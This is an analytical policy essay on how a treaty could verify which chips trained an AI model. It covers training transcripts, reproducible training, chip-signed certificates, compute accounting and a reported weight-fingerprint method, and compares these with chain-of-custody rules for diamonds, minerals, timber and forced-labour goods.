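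Choi and colleagues tested these ideas mainly on a version of GPT-2, an early language model, with 124 million parameters and 8.8 billion training tokens. Training it took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations by the usual formula, or 1/500,000 of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. When they joined two separate runs and presented them as one, the weights jumped abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having been trained on the earlier text. They could also detect segments in which the developer had skipped some of the declared text.

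Secret additions were harder to find. Adding 50% more text of the same kind to a segment, or 5% of a different kind, moved the weights noticeably further than expected, but smaller additions could go undetected. The procedure also does not cover reinforcement learning, because nobody can commit in advance to attempts the model has not yet generated, so it would miss that stage of Cursor's work on Composer 2. Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal and do not claim the tests would defeat every attack.

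A more basic problem for a made-with rule is that the transcript can establish how much computing the declared training took, but not which chips were used. A developer could train on smuggled chips, keep an accurate transcript of the data, and pass every test.

### Why different chips give different weights

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the sum to 100, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Types of GPU differ in the number and size of their processing units, so they split up long sums differently. The discrepancies are tiny, but they grow during training because each step builds on the result of the last.

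*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) compared training runs on three types of Nvidia GPU. Repeating a run gave identical weights only if the type of GPU stayed the same. An image classifier was still about equally accurate on all three types (between 89.9% and 90.7%). A verifier using a different type of chip from the original would therefore have to accept an approximate match, and earlier research had found that forgers could exploit that tolerance.

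Their solution is to calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each operation, which removes most of the discrepancies. Occasionally, two chips still produce values on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so one rounds up and the other rounds down. The developer therefore logs which way its chips rounded in close cases, and the verifier rounds the same way.

With these logs, the verifier's weights matched the trainer's exactly for every pairing of the three GPU types. The models were small: an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model that was only fine-tuned. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the verifier's repeat took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Srivastava and colleagues left the problem of training across many chips to future work. The slowdown might also be worse for developers like Cursor, which used 4-bit and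 8-bit numbers to save time.

Exact matching makes disputes easier to settle. The two sides can compare hashes of their checkpoints, starting in the middle of the run and halving the disputed part each time. With a thousand checkpoints, they can find the first one that differs in about ten comparisons, and a judge then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

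But the method works by removing the chip's influence on the weights, and under a made-with rule that influence could be useful evidence. If the developer kept no rounding logs, a verifier could repeat a segment of training on both the declared type of chip and a controlled type, and see which one reproduced the next checkpoint exactly. This should be more reliable than looking for a hardware fingerprint in published weights, because the verifier would know the starting weights and the data. Srivastava and colleagues did not test this use of their findings. Even if the test worked on a large cluster, it would identify only the type of chip, not how the developer obtained it.

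### Chips that sign for their own work

A digital signature could identify the individual chip. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside each chip and publishes a matching public key. When the chip finishes a job, it hashes the starting weights, the code, the data and the resulting weights, and signs the list of hashes. Anyone can hash the released model, compare the hash with the signed list, and use the public key to confirm which chip signed it. If the treaty's members also kept a register of chips and their owners, a verifier could check whether the developer held that chip lawfully.

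A real model would need a chain of these certificates, running from the random starting weights through the main training and fine-tuning to the file the developer releases. Each certificate would have to begin with the weights that the previous one ended with. If the developer quantised the model afterwards, the new file would need its own certificate. Any gap in the chain could hide a training run on other chips.

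Baker and colleagues also propose certificates for a model's outputs, which would confirm that a particular model wrote a particular text. These would help verify reinforcement learning, because the chips that generate a model's attempts would also have to sign certificates for them.

Some of the necessary hardware exists. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing, a feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and signs a statement of what ran. The UK's AI Security Institute used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the software group OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. An open-source tool also exists that produces a limited form of training certificate.

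Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand attacks by a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Srivastava and colleagues point out that extracting the key from a single GPU can be enough to defeat the system. A developer could use the key from one lawful chip to sign records of work done on smuggled chips.

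The manufacturer may also be untrustworthy. If a Chinese developer says it used Huawei chips, and China is outside the treaty, the keys come from a company that the Chinese government could pressure to sign false statements. To check the developer's claim, the verifier could buy a Huawei chip and repeat a segment of the training run on it, if the developer shared its checkpoints and data.

One proposal, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), moves the security out of the AI chip. In the version Scher and Thiergart consider most promising in the near term, a separate processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory for comparison with the declared job, and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. Both sides would have to trust the processor's design.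 Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

Baker and colleagues describe a related device that would sample the data passing between chips. To capture all that traffic, manufacturers would have to redesign the networking hardware around the chips. Their 2025 survey describes FlexHEG as still a research proposal, with $4.1 million in grants awarded in 2024.

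### A bill of materials signed by the data centre

A simpler option is for whoever runs the data centre to sign the record. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that does this. The prototype produces an AI bill of materials, a standard list of what went into a model, similar to the component lists that software companies attach to their products. Model descriptions on sites like Hugging Face contain some of the same information, but the developers write those themselves.

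Customers of AIBoMGen upload a dataset, a model and settings, and the platform trains the model. They cannot run their own code, because it could interfere with the record. The platform then hashes the inputs and outputs and signs the list, called a bill of materials. Producing the bill took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

The researchers ran these tests on one machine with an RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card, and the platform supports only simple classification and regression tasks. A company training a large language model would not accept such a narrow choice of tasks. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that secure hardware could later let customers run their own code. They also leave to future work a way to link the bills of successive models into a full lineage, which a treaty would need if it counted parent and teacher models.

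Their design still suits rented chips. A cloud company in a treaty member's territory knows which chips it owns and which customer used them, and it can lose its licence for lying. Its bill of materials would therefore be credible even if the chips could not sign anything. To satisfy a made-with rule, the bill would have to list the chips used, which the prototype was not designed to prove.

### Accounting for all the other chips

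So far the verifier has checked only the training that the developer declared. Compute accounting could expose undeclared training, if the jobs an operator reported did not explain how its chips had spent their time. One of the methods Baker and colleagues describe uses this formula:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × share of peak speed achieved)

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second (about that of an H100). Over 90 days it has 21.6 million chip-hours available, and the operator declares jobs totalling 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If the verifier assumes that the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the declared jobs explain

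2.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4) ≈ 19.4 million chip-hours.

That leaves 2.2 million chip-hours, or 10%. The chips could do 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, nearly enough to train DeepSeek-V3.

The result depends heavily on the assumed speed. If the operator had actually reached 50% of peak, the declared jobs would have taken only 15.6 million chip-hours, leaving 6 million, enough to train more than three models like V3. The verifier could assume 50% to be safe, but then an honest operator that ran at 40% would seem to be hiding a fifth of its chip-hours. Power meters and other sensors could narrow the range, although Baker and colleagues stress that there is no simple way to infer a chip's rate of computation from outside.

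Scher and Thiergart suggest preventing some chips from joining a large training run. An operator could divide its chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, but it could not exchange training updates with other groups quickly enough to be useful. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. This leaves a serious loophole in a made-with rule, though, because text is small enough to pass through a slow connection. Groups of smuggled chips could still generate a teacher model's answers for distillation, or attempts at tasks for reinforcement learning.

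Scher and Thiergart also estimated how long various measures would take to develop. Their figures date from November 2024 and assume strong political support.

| Measure | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips in data centres | High | Under 1 year |
| Registry of training transcripts | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
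| Repeating parts of declared runs | Medium | 1–5 years |
| FlexHEG devices | Medium | 2–5 years |

Governments could thus set up registers fairly quickly, but the technical means of checking the transcripts would take longer. Baker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in July 2025, expecting that states could evade the technical measures until much more research was done, but that staff interviews and whistleblower protections could start sooner. Training a large model involves many potential witnesses. OpenAI, for example, credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computing.

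### What a developer outside the treaty can prove

Suppose China stays outside the treaty, and a Chinese company trains a model on 2,000 permitted chips. The company produces an unbroken chain of certificates from the random starting weights to the released file. If the signatures are sound, the verifier can conclude that those chips made every change to the weights. This establishes the direct share, provided the treaty does not also count the chips that generated training material.

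Even if the certificates for the final run are accurate, the company may have had help from controlled chips. It could have used smuggled ones to try out hundreds of settings beforehand, or to generate training text with another model. To rule out such help, a verifier would have to account for a whole country's computing, including every large cluster belonging to the company, its suppliers or its government, and show that no clusters were hidden.

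A non-party has no duty to allow that kind of inspection, and a company cannot agree to it on its government's behalf. The treaty's members would have to rely mostly on their intelligence services, which Baker and colleagues note can work without the other side's consent. Even an honest foreign developer therefore could not meet a treaty requirement to prove that no controlled chip had contributed to its model in any way.

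A narrower, more realistic requirement would be for the developer to supply certificates for its own training run, name any parent or teacher models, and document where its data came from. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could take a random sample of the data and ask for the source of each item. The developer would point to a public dataset, name a supplier or, for text written by a model, produce the program that generated it. The developer could still conceal some sources, but it would have to lie about specific items that the verifier could investigate.

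Whether a company would volunteer this evidence depends on what it sells and what it would have to reveal. The technical cost looks modest. If keeping records had slowed DeepSeek-V3's training as much as it slowed the training of Srivastava and colleagues' small models, the $5.6 million run would have cost between $1.1 million and $2.2 million more. A company that earns hundreds of millions of dollars from foreign customers would pay that to keep them.

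Having to disclose secrets would deter developers much more. The verifier needs the training data, the code and the checkpoints, which are a closed developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart expect that in some futures governments might guard this information as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. Like Baker and colleagues, they propose running the checks in a data centre that both sides control, which would release little more than a verdict. It would be difficult to build one that rival governments both trust, and a non-party that opposed the treaty could forbid its companies to take part.

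A company that publishes its weights has less to hide, though it may still keep its data and code secret. But it also has fewer foreign sales to protect. The strongest candidate for proving training history this way is a company that sells access to a closed model abroad and trained it entirely on permitted chips. It could avoid most of the problems with signatures by renting those chips in a treaty member's data centre and letting the operator certify the run. The member's government could then inspect the company's work or cut off its access to the chips.

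If companies that trained on permitted chips came forward with evidence, a developer's refusal to do so would be more suspicious, and a rebuttable presumption against silent developers would be easier to defend. But this reasoning holds only if honest developers have a practical way to prove which chips they used. A company whose permitted chips cannot sign records, and whose government bars foreign verifiers, would look the same as one that trained on smuggled chips.

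## Reading the training hardware from published weights

A verifier may be able to learn something about the chips that trained a model from its published weights, without the developer's help. There may be few other clues. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no public evidence of which chips were used to train more than 40% of the models it studied.

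Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit research group Unemployment Labs, published a way to identify training hardware from a model's weights on 12 November 2026. The group's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports that six recent models from four Chinese developers carry a hardware fingerprint (a statistical trace of the kind of chip that created the weights) matching Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Blackwell is the generation after Hopper, which includes the H100, H200 and H800. Exporters need an American licence to send Blackwell chips to China, and Unemployment Labs knows of none for these companies.

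### How a chip leaves a trace in the weights

Before training starts, software fills the model with random-looking numbers. PyTorch, the most widely used software for developing models on Nvidia chips, generates them with an algorithm called Philox. Philox starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed and settings always produce the same numbers.

A large model needs billions of starting values, so the chip divides the work among threads, which are small tasks that run in parallel. Each thread produces its own sequence of numbers and writes them into the table of weights at regular intervals. Kasanmascheff repeats DePue's simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. With 48 threads, the first thread fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 threads, it writes the same three numbers to positions 1, 41 and 81.

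On a real chip, the number of threads depends on the number of processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives 2,048 threads per core for large tables of weights on both Hopper and Blackwell:

threads = cores × 2,048

| Chips | Cores | Threads | First positions filled by thread 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
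| H100, H200, H800 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 | 1; 270,337; 540,673 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 | 1; 303,105; 606,209 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 | 1; 311,297; 622,593 |

In this layout, each thread writes its first number to its own position, so the first 270,336 positions hold the same numbers on all of these chips. A Hopper chip has no more threads than that, so its position 270,337 holds the second number from thread 1, while on a Blackwell chip that position holds the first number from thread 270,337. Anyone who knew the seed and could see the starting weights could therefore work out how many cores the chip had.

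Training changes most of the starting weights but leaves some almost untouched. A language model stores a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and some tokens never appear in the training text, such as those a developer reserves for later use. The rows for these tokens can keep their exact starting values. Many other weights still weakly resemble their starting values. This resemblance is similar to the faint preferences that Tong and colleagues used to identify related models.

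A weak resemblance can still be strong evidence if it extends over enough weights. In a simple correlation test, the score in standard deviations, or sigma, is roughly

correlation × √(number of weights compared).

A correlation of 0.01 would be impossible to distinguish from chance over a hundred weights. Over 25 million weights, the same correlation gives a score of 0.01 × √25,000,000, or 50 sigma.

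### How DePue tested for a match

An outsider does not know the seed, so DePue had to search for it. This means computing the starting values for each possible seed and number of threads, putting them in the corresponding order and comparing them with the published weights. His search covered about 6 trillion combinations.

With so many attempts, some wrong combinations will look right by luck. Comparisons of unrelated numbers exceed 5 sigma about once in 3.5 million tries, so 6 trillion tries would produce more than a million such scores. Unemployment Labs expects the best accidental match in the search to reach about 8 sigma. The strongest result for each of the six models is between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the weakest test in the report reaches 20 sigma. DePue also tried the recovered settings on weights he had kept out of the search, where a lucky match should have failed.

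These scores make luck an implausible explanation, but they would not reveal a mistake in the method. To look for one, DePue checked 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and his readings agreed with all 24 disclosures. For example, he read Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra as trained on a 152-core chip, and Nvidia's technical report names the GB200 for one phase of the model's training. The sample is small, though, and a method that misread one model in ten would still get all 24 right about 8% of the time.

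The tests on physical chips are more convincing. DePue recovered the same seed from DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which came out 16 months apart, and ran unmodified PyTorch with that seed on an H100 and a B300. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that the H100 reproduced all 57,344 of V3's surviving starting values and that the B300 could not.

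V4-Flash gave the opposite result. The B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows bit for bit, while the H100 reproduced none. Another 16 rows correlated strongly with the B300's output, and training had partly altered the remaining 8. Kasanmascheff adds that changing the seed by one broke the matches.

DePue also rented a GB200, which reproduced all 13 surviving rows he tested from Moonshot's Kimi K3. He reports no such confirmation on physical Blackwell chips for the other four models.

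### Which models matched which chips

| Developer | Models that read as Hopper | Models that read as Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026), B200 or B300; V4-Pro (April 2026), GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 (July 2025); Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) and Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026), GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026), B200 or B300 |
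| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026), GB200 or GB300 |
| Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi, StepFun | The newest models DePue could read | None found |
| Meituan | None found | None found |

Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with further training, so the six Blackwell readings may come from only five original training runs. Another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, is built mostly on Hopper-era weights, but a small part of it matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot may have added new weights to an old model. A single reading from one part of the file would have missed the difference.

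A Hopper fingerprint does not distinguish the H100 from the H800, because both chips have 132 cores. Nvidia designed the H800 for China, with slower connections between chips than the H100, to stay within the American limits of the time. DeepSeek and Moonshot themselves disclosed that they had used H800s. If Nvidia ever sold a permitted version of Blackwell with 148 cores, it would be just as hard to distinguish from a restricted B200 by this method.

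Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", which are large groups of chips designed specifically for AI. DePue found no Nvidia fingerprint in the model's weights, which is consistent with Meituan's account but does not prove it. DePue also found no recognisable signature in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but this does not show that DeepSeek avoided Nvidia chips.

Another company's chip could also produce a Blackwell reading. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, points out that the finding rests on one inferred number, the thread count. AMD's MI300X normally has 304 compute units, its equivalent of cores, but an operator can limit it to 148 or 152. DePue did this on a physical MI300X and reproduced both layouts.

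For V4-Flash, he could tell Nvidia chips from AMD chips because they round some results differently. Among the surviving starting values, 377 should differ between the two. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia, none matched AMD, and 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had changed them.

DePue could not make this distinction for the other five models, including Kimi K3, despite the successful test on a GB200. He considers AMD very unlikely, since a developer would have needed to apply the same unusual setting across the chips that created the weights. This seems reasonable, although 152 is half the number of compute units in an MI300X, which makes that setting somewhat more plausible than 148. The doubt may not matter much to a treaty that controlled both chips, since either explanation could count as use of controlled hardware. The United States also restricts exports of the AMD chip to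 China.

### What a match leaves open

The fingerprint shows what kind of chip created the starting weights, but not that the same chips did the training. Even if each of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion starting values had taken a hundred operations to create, the total would be about 7 × 10¹³ operations. Training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, roughly 50 billion times as many. The fingerprint is therefore direct evidence about a negligible part of the computing, and it cannot be used to calculate the direct share that a treaty might use as its threshold.

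Most developers probably have little reason to create a model's initial weights on one kind of chip and train it on another, so a model whose initial weights were created on Blackwell chips was likely trained on them too. But a company may start a model on one system and move it to another when more chips become available.

A model can also inherit its fingerprint from an earlier one. If a company fine-tuned Kimi K3 entirely on permitted chips, the new model's fingerprint could still match a GB200 or GB300. An official could look for a shared origin with a toolkit like the one in Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). If the company instead distilled Kimi K3 into fresh weights, the fingerprint would come from the chips on which the student's training began, and officials couldn't use it to identify the teacher's chips.

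Unemployment Labs also estimated how many chips the developers used, but those numbers do not come from the fingerprint. They come from dividing each model's estimated training compute by what one chip could do in the time:

number of chips ≈ training compute ÷ (peak operations per second × 35% × seconds of training)

The report assumes that the chips that started each model also trained it, and that training took two to three months in most cases. Its best estimates range from 500–600 chips for MiniMax-M3 to 2,000–3,000 for Kimi K3. The same method gives 2,000–2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. The estimates for the newer models are much less certain. For V4-Flash, the estimate is 1,000–1,500 chips, but the full range is 250 to 4,500.

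Some press figures differ from those now in Unemployment Labs' report, which puts the cost of the largest clusters at $150 million to $200 million. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* gives $200 million to $300 million. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* notes that Unemployment Labs revised its report on the day of publication and is not confident in its chip counts.

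The weights also do not show where the chips were or who owned them. A B300 leaves the same fingerprint in Shanghai as in Kuala Lumpur, whether the developer bought it, rented it or got it from a smuggler. So, as Unemployment Labs states, the fingerprint cannot show that anyone broke the law.

Legality would depend on the facts of each deal. Tom's Hardware wrote in mid-November that, as far as it could tell, Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwell chips abroad. BIS disputes this for some past deals, and its new control on large data centres took effect a few days after the article appeared. For chip purchases, Commerce Department guidance from May 2026, which Kasanmascheff describes, extends the licence requirement to companies outside China whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

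### Checks and replies since publication

The results still have little outside confirmation. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked them independently, but he does not name the researchers, and readers cannot tell what they checked. Both companies compete with the developers in question.

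Soha also cites a 14 November analysis from New Runtime, which found that the public code repository had data for five sets of weights, but not yet for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Kasanmascheff reports that DePue offers his scripts, selected rows and test results to reviewers on request.

A dispute over this evidence should be easier to settle than one over a company's private records, because the weights are public. Another laboratory could download V4-Flash, rent a B300 and run the same code. If the rows matched again, DeepSeek would struggle to dismiss the result as a statistical accident or an invention by its rivals. Until somebody does this and publishes the results, readers have to take DePue's word for the physical tests.

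The Vanguard found no comment from the companies named in the report. In December 2025, The Information had reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips. The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia calls report of China’s DeepSeek using banned Blackwell chips ‘far-fetched’* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson who said the company had seen no evidence of the alleged scheme, in which smugglers dismantled data centres and rebuilt them elsewhere. DePue's results are consistent with Nvidia's statement, because DeepSeek could have used Blackwell chips in a foreign data centre.

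### How much the test is worth as customs evidence

Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* asks whether governments could now enforce chip controls by analysing the products made with the chips. One study has now tried this for AI models, whereas the ozone panel knew of no study that had tried it for parts cleaned with CFCs. The test does not damage the model, and it may also work on fine-tuned copies, where a simple comparison of files would not.

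Members of a treaty would still have to agree on which weights to test, how far a score must exceed the best chance match, and whether a second laboratory must reproduce the result on a physical chip. The ozone panel had no agreed level of residue, but here DePue's estimate of the chance level gives a starting point. A threshold of 20 sigma would be far above that level.

For open-weight models already released, a clear match is strong evidence of the type of chip that created the weights. It would justify demanding the developer's training records and could support a rebuttable presumption that the same type of chip did the training. An honest developer could respond by showing that it had rented the Blackwell chips from an approved data centre, moved the training to other hardware, or started from someone else's model.

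A match alone should not be enough for a ban unless the treaty prohibits any model whose training began on that type of chip. A Hopper reading should not clear a model either, since Hopper includes several chips and the reading reveals little about later training. A model with no reading should be treated like any other model whose hardware is unknown.

The test will be less reliable for future models. It depends on common software and on training that leaves enough of the starting values intact, and it had already failed on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash before DePue published the method. Developers who expect the test can also prepare for it. A Blackwell match in a model released next year would still be worth investigating, but the lack of a match would be very weak evidence that the model was trained on other chips.

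An outside investigator cannot run the test on closed models because it needs the weights. This is a serious gap, since a made-with rule puts the most pressure on companies that sell access to closed models abroad. A treaty could provide for such a company to disclose only the rows for unused tokens, which should reveal little about what the model learned. But the verifier would need proof that the rows came from the model on sale, which also requires the developer's cooperation.

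## What timber, minerals, diamonds and forced-labour rules show about proof

Most goods don't show where their materials came from or how they were produced. A phone looks the same whether or not an armed group taxed the miners who dug up its tantalum, and a shirt looks the same whoever picked the cotton. Governments have still restricted goods on these grounds for years, mostly by asking for a chain of custody, meaning records that track a material from its source through each change of hands.

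| Rule | Who must show what | Main document | Where officials or auditors look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimberley Process (diamonds) | Exporting government: the stones did not finance rebels | Certificate for each parcel | Export and import of rough stones |
| Dodd-Frank Act, section 1502 (minerals) | Companies that report to the US securities regulator: they inquired into their minerals' origin | Annual public report | Smelters, through private audits |
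| EU conflict minerals regulation | Importers: they checked their suppliers | Purchase records and audits | EU importers and foreign smelters |
| US Lacey Act (timber) | Importer: species and country of harvest | Import declaration | US border |
| EU deforestation regulation | First seller in the EU: legal harvest, no recent deforestation | Statement with plot coordinates | First sale in the EU |
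| Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act | Importer: no link to Xinjiang, or no forced labour | Production and purchase records | US ports |
| EU carbon border adjustment | Importer: emissions from making the goods | Annual declaration | Importer and foreign factory |

### Diamonds and the limits of a definition

The Kimberley Process began in 2003, after rebels in countries such as Sierra Leone, Angola and Liberia had funded their wars with diamonds. Governments in the scheme seal each parcel of rough diamonds and issue a certificate that states its weight and value, and declares it free of conflict diamonds. They may not trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. Nearly all producers and trading centres belong to it, so a country that stayed out would have almost nowhere to sell. The scheme is the closest working precedent for using trade restrictions to make states join an agreement,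 although it needed a waiver from world trade rules.

A certificate's reliability depends on how well the exporting government controls its own diggers and dealers. The certificate for a parcel of stones from several countries need not name them all, and polished diamonds need no certificate. Implausible quantities have been easier to catch than false origins. In 2004 the scheme expelled the Republic of Congo, which was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for.

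The certificate also rules out only conflict diamonds, which the scheme defines, according to the trade magazine JCK, as "rough diamonds used by rebel movements to finance wars against legitimate governments". In 2008 Zimbabwe's army took over the Marange diamond fields and killed more than 200 people, according to Human Rights Watch. The killers worked for the government, so the stones fell outside the definition, and a Marange certificate could be genuine and accurate without disclosing the killings. The scheme restricted Marange exports in 2009 over smuggling and poor controls, then let them resume in 2011. The campaign group Global Witness, which had helped to create the scheme, left in protest.

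Members can change the definition only by consensus, and in November 2025 they failed to reach it for the third year running, as *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamond reform* recounts. African producers wanted to add violence by militias, mercenaries and other non-state groups. The EU, Canada, the United Kingdom and others refused because the new text still left out violence by states. They wanted the definition to cover Russian diamonds that help fund the war in Ukraine, according to The Northern Miner's *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamonds*. *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer*, from the Belgian research institute IPIS, argues that the whole scheme conceals more problems than it resolves.

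A treaty on AI would have the same problem with its list of controlled chips, which would need updating far more often. If adding each new generation of chips required every party's consent, one party could keep the newest chips off the list for years.

### Minerals and the smelters

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, an American financial law of 2010, requires companies to report each year on whether the tantalum, tin, tungsten or gold in their products may come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups profit from mining. It does not ban the use of these minerals. A company first asks its suppliers where the minerals came from. If the answers point to the region, the company must investigate the minerals' source and chain of custody.

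GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the last of the reports Congress required from its audit office, examined a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 filings from 2023. An estimated 62% of the companies that investigated could not determine whether their minerals came from the region, with a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. The share was 44% for 2020, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2021), and 53% for 2022, so there is no sign of improvement.

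The main obstacle is the length of the supply chain. One company may have around 1,000 suppliers in many tiers, and some electronic parts move back and forth between factories several times. Of the companies that surveyed their suppliers, 42% did not get replies from all of them. Companies therefore concentrate on smelters and refiners, which GAO calls a "choke point" because there are relatively few of them. Smelters also usually blend ore from different places, and after that nobody can trace the metal to a mine. About 79% of the companies relied on audits of smelters.

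Neither the American rule nor the European one binds most smelters directly. The EU regulation has applied to importers since January 2021, but IPIS's *The EU Conflict Minerals Regulation* found that most of them buy from smelters outside the EU that often don't fully disclose where their minerals come from. According to GAO, some smelters have dropped out of audit programmes, arguing that the American rule doesn't apply to many of their direct customers.

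Before the ore reaches a smelter, the usual proof of origin is a numbered tag on each bag. Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026) alleges that smugglers use the largest tagging scheme, ITSCI, to launder coltan (the ore of tantalum) from Congolese mines held by the armed group M23. A smuggler told investigators that an exporter in Kigali puts Rwandan tags on the bags after they cross the border. All eight smelters that processed Rwandan coltan had passed their audits, according to a summary in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Apple, Microsoft, Sony and others linked to conflict coltan*.

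Canadian Mining Journal's *Conflict coltan from Congo linked to Sony, Microsoft, Nvidia supply chains* reports that ITSCI maintains its system works and that a second tagging scheme, Better Mining, denies tagging conflict coltan. The general allegation is credible because Global Witness relied on trade data, fieldwork and more than 70 interviews, and GAO cites earlier United Nations evidence of the same kind of fraud. Nvidia, whose supply chain the ore probably reached, did not respond to Global Witness.

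GAO also examined whether the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo and found no evidence that it had. Fighting spread around small gold mines, perhaps because armed groups moved to the mineral that is hardest to trace.

### Timber, coordinates and laboratory tests

Since 2008 the Lacey Act has made it an offence to import wood harvested in breach of the source country's laws. Importers declare the species and the country of harvest, but the government has to prove that the wood was illegal. In 2015 the flooring retailer Lumber Liquidators pleaded guilty to charges that included false import declarations and paid more than $13 million. Such cases are rare because they take years.

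The EU deforestation regulation puts the burden of proof on the seller. Whoever first sells wood, cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber or soya in the EU must file the coordinates of the land it came from. Officials can then check satellite images for forest that disappeared after 2020. The EU has postponed the rule twice, so there is no evidence yet on how well it works. It is now due to apply from 30 December 2026, and from 30 June 2027 for most of the smallest businesses, according to the European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments*.

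Coordinates let an official check the plot, but they do not show that a particular plank came from it. Laboratories can test part of that claim. They can identify the kinds of tree used in paper or board by examining its fibres under a microscope. They can also measure the proportions of heavy and light isotopes of elements such as oxygen in wood, which depend partly on local rainfall, and compare them with samples from known forests. Either test can show that the paperwork is wrong, but not that the felling was legal.

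Wiedenhoeft and colleagues (2019) examined the wood in 73 products from American retailers and found at least one false or misleading claim for 62% of them. They also tested American wood experts, whose accuracy ranged from 6% to 92%. A treaty that relied on hardware fingerprints would need similar tests of its laboratories, using models whose training chips were known. Like an isotope test, a fingerprint would be most useful for contradicting a declaration. If a developer declared that it had started a new model on Hopper chips and the weights matched Blackwell, officials would know that something was wrong without having to prove the whole training history.

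### Forced labour and the presumption against the importer

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, creates a rebuttable presumption that anything made "wholly or in part" in China's Xinjiang region is the product of forced labour, and American customs officers keep such goods out. An importer can argue that its goods have no connection with Xinjiang. Otherwise it has to show by "clear and convincing evidence", according to US Customs and Border Protection's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Statistics*, that nobody used forced labour to make them. The law sets no minimum share for Xinjiang content and covers goods from third countries, so the presumption applies to a shirt made in Vietnam if its thread contains Xinjiang cotton.

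By early 2026, officers had reviewed more than 18,000 shipments worth about $3.81 billion. The American law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) counts about 7,325 shipments stopped in the year to September 2025, of which about 6.5% entered the country. In roughly the law's first year, 38% were released, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forced Labor Enforcement Efforts Increasing*.

Holland & Knight (2026) give much higher recent figures of 17,651 shipments detained and 10,959 refused between October 2024 and April 2026. These are hard to reconcile with Troutman's figures, and the two firms may be using different measures from the same government website. On either count, most detained shipments do not get in.

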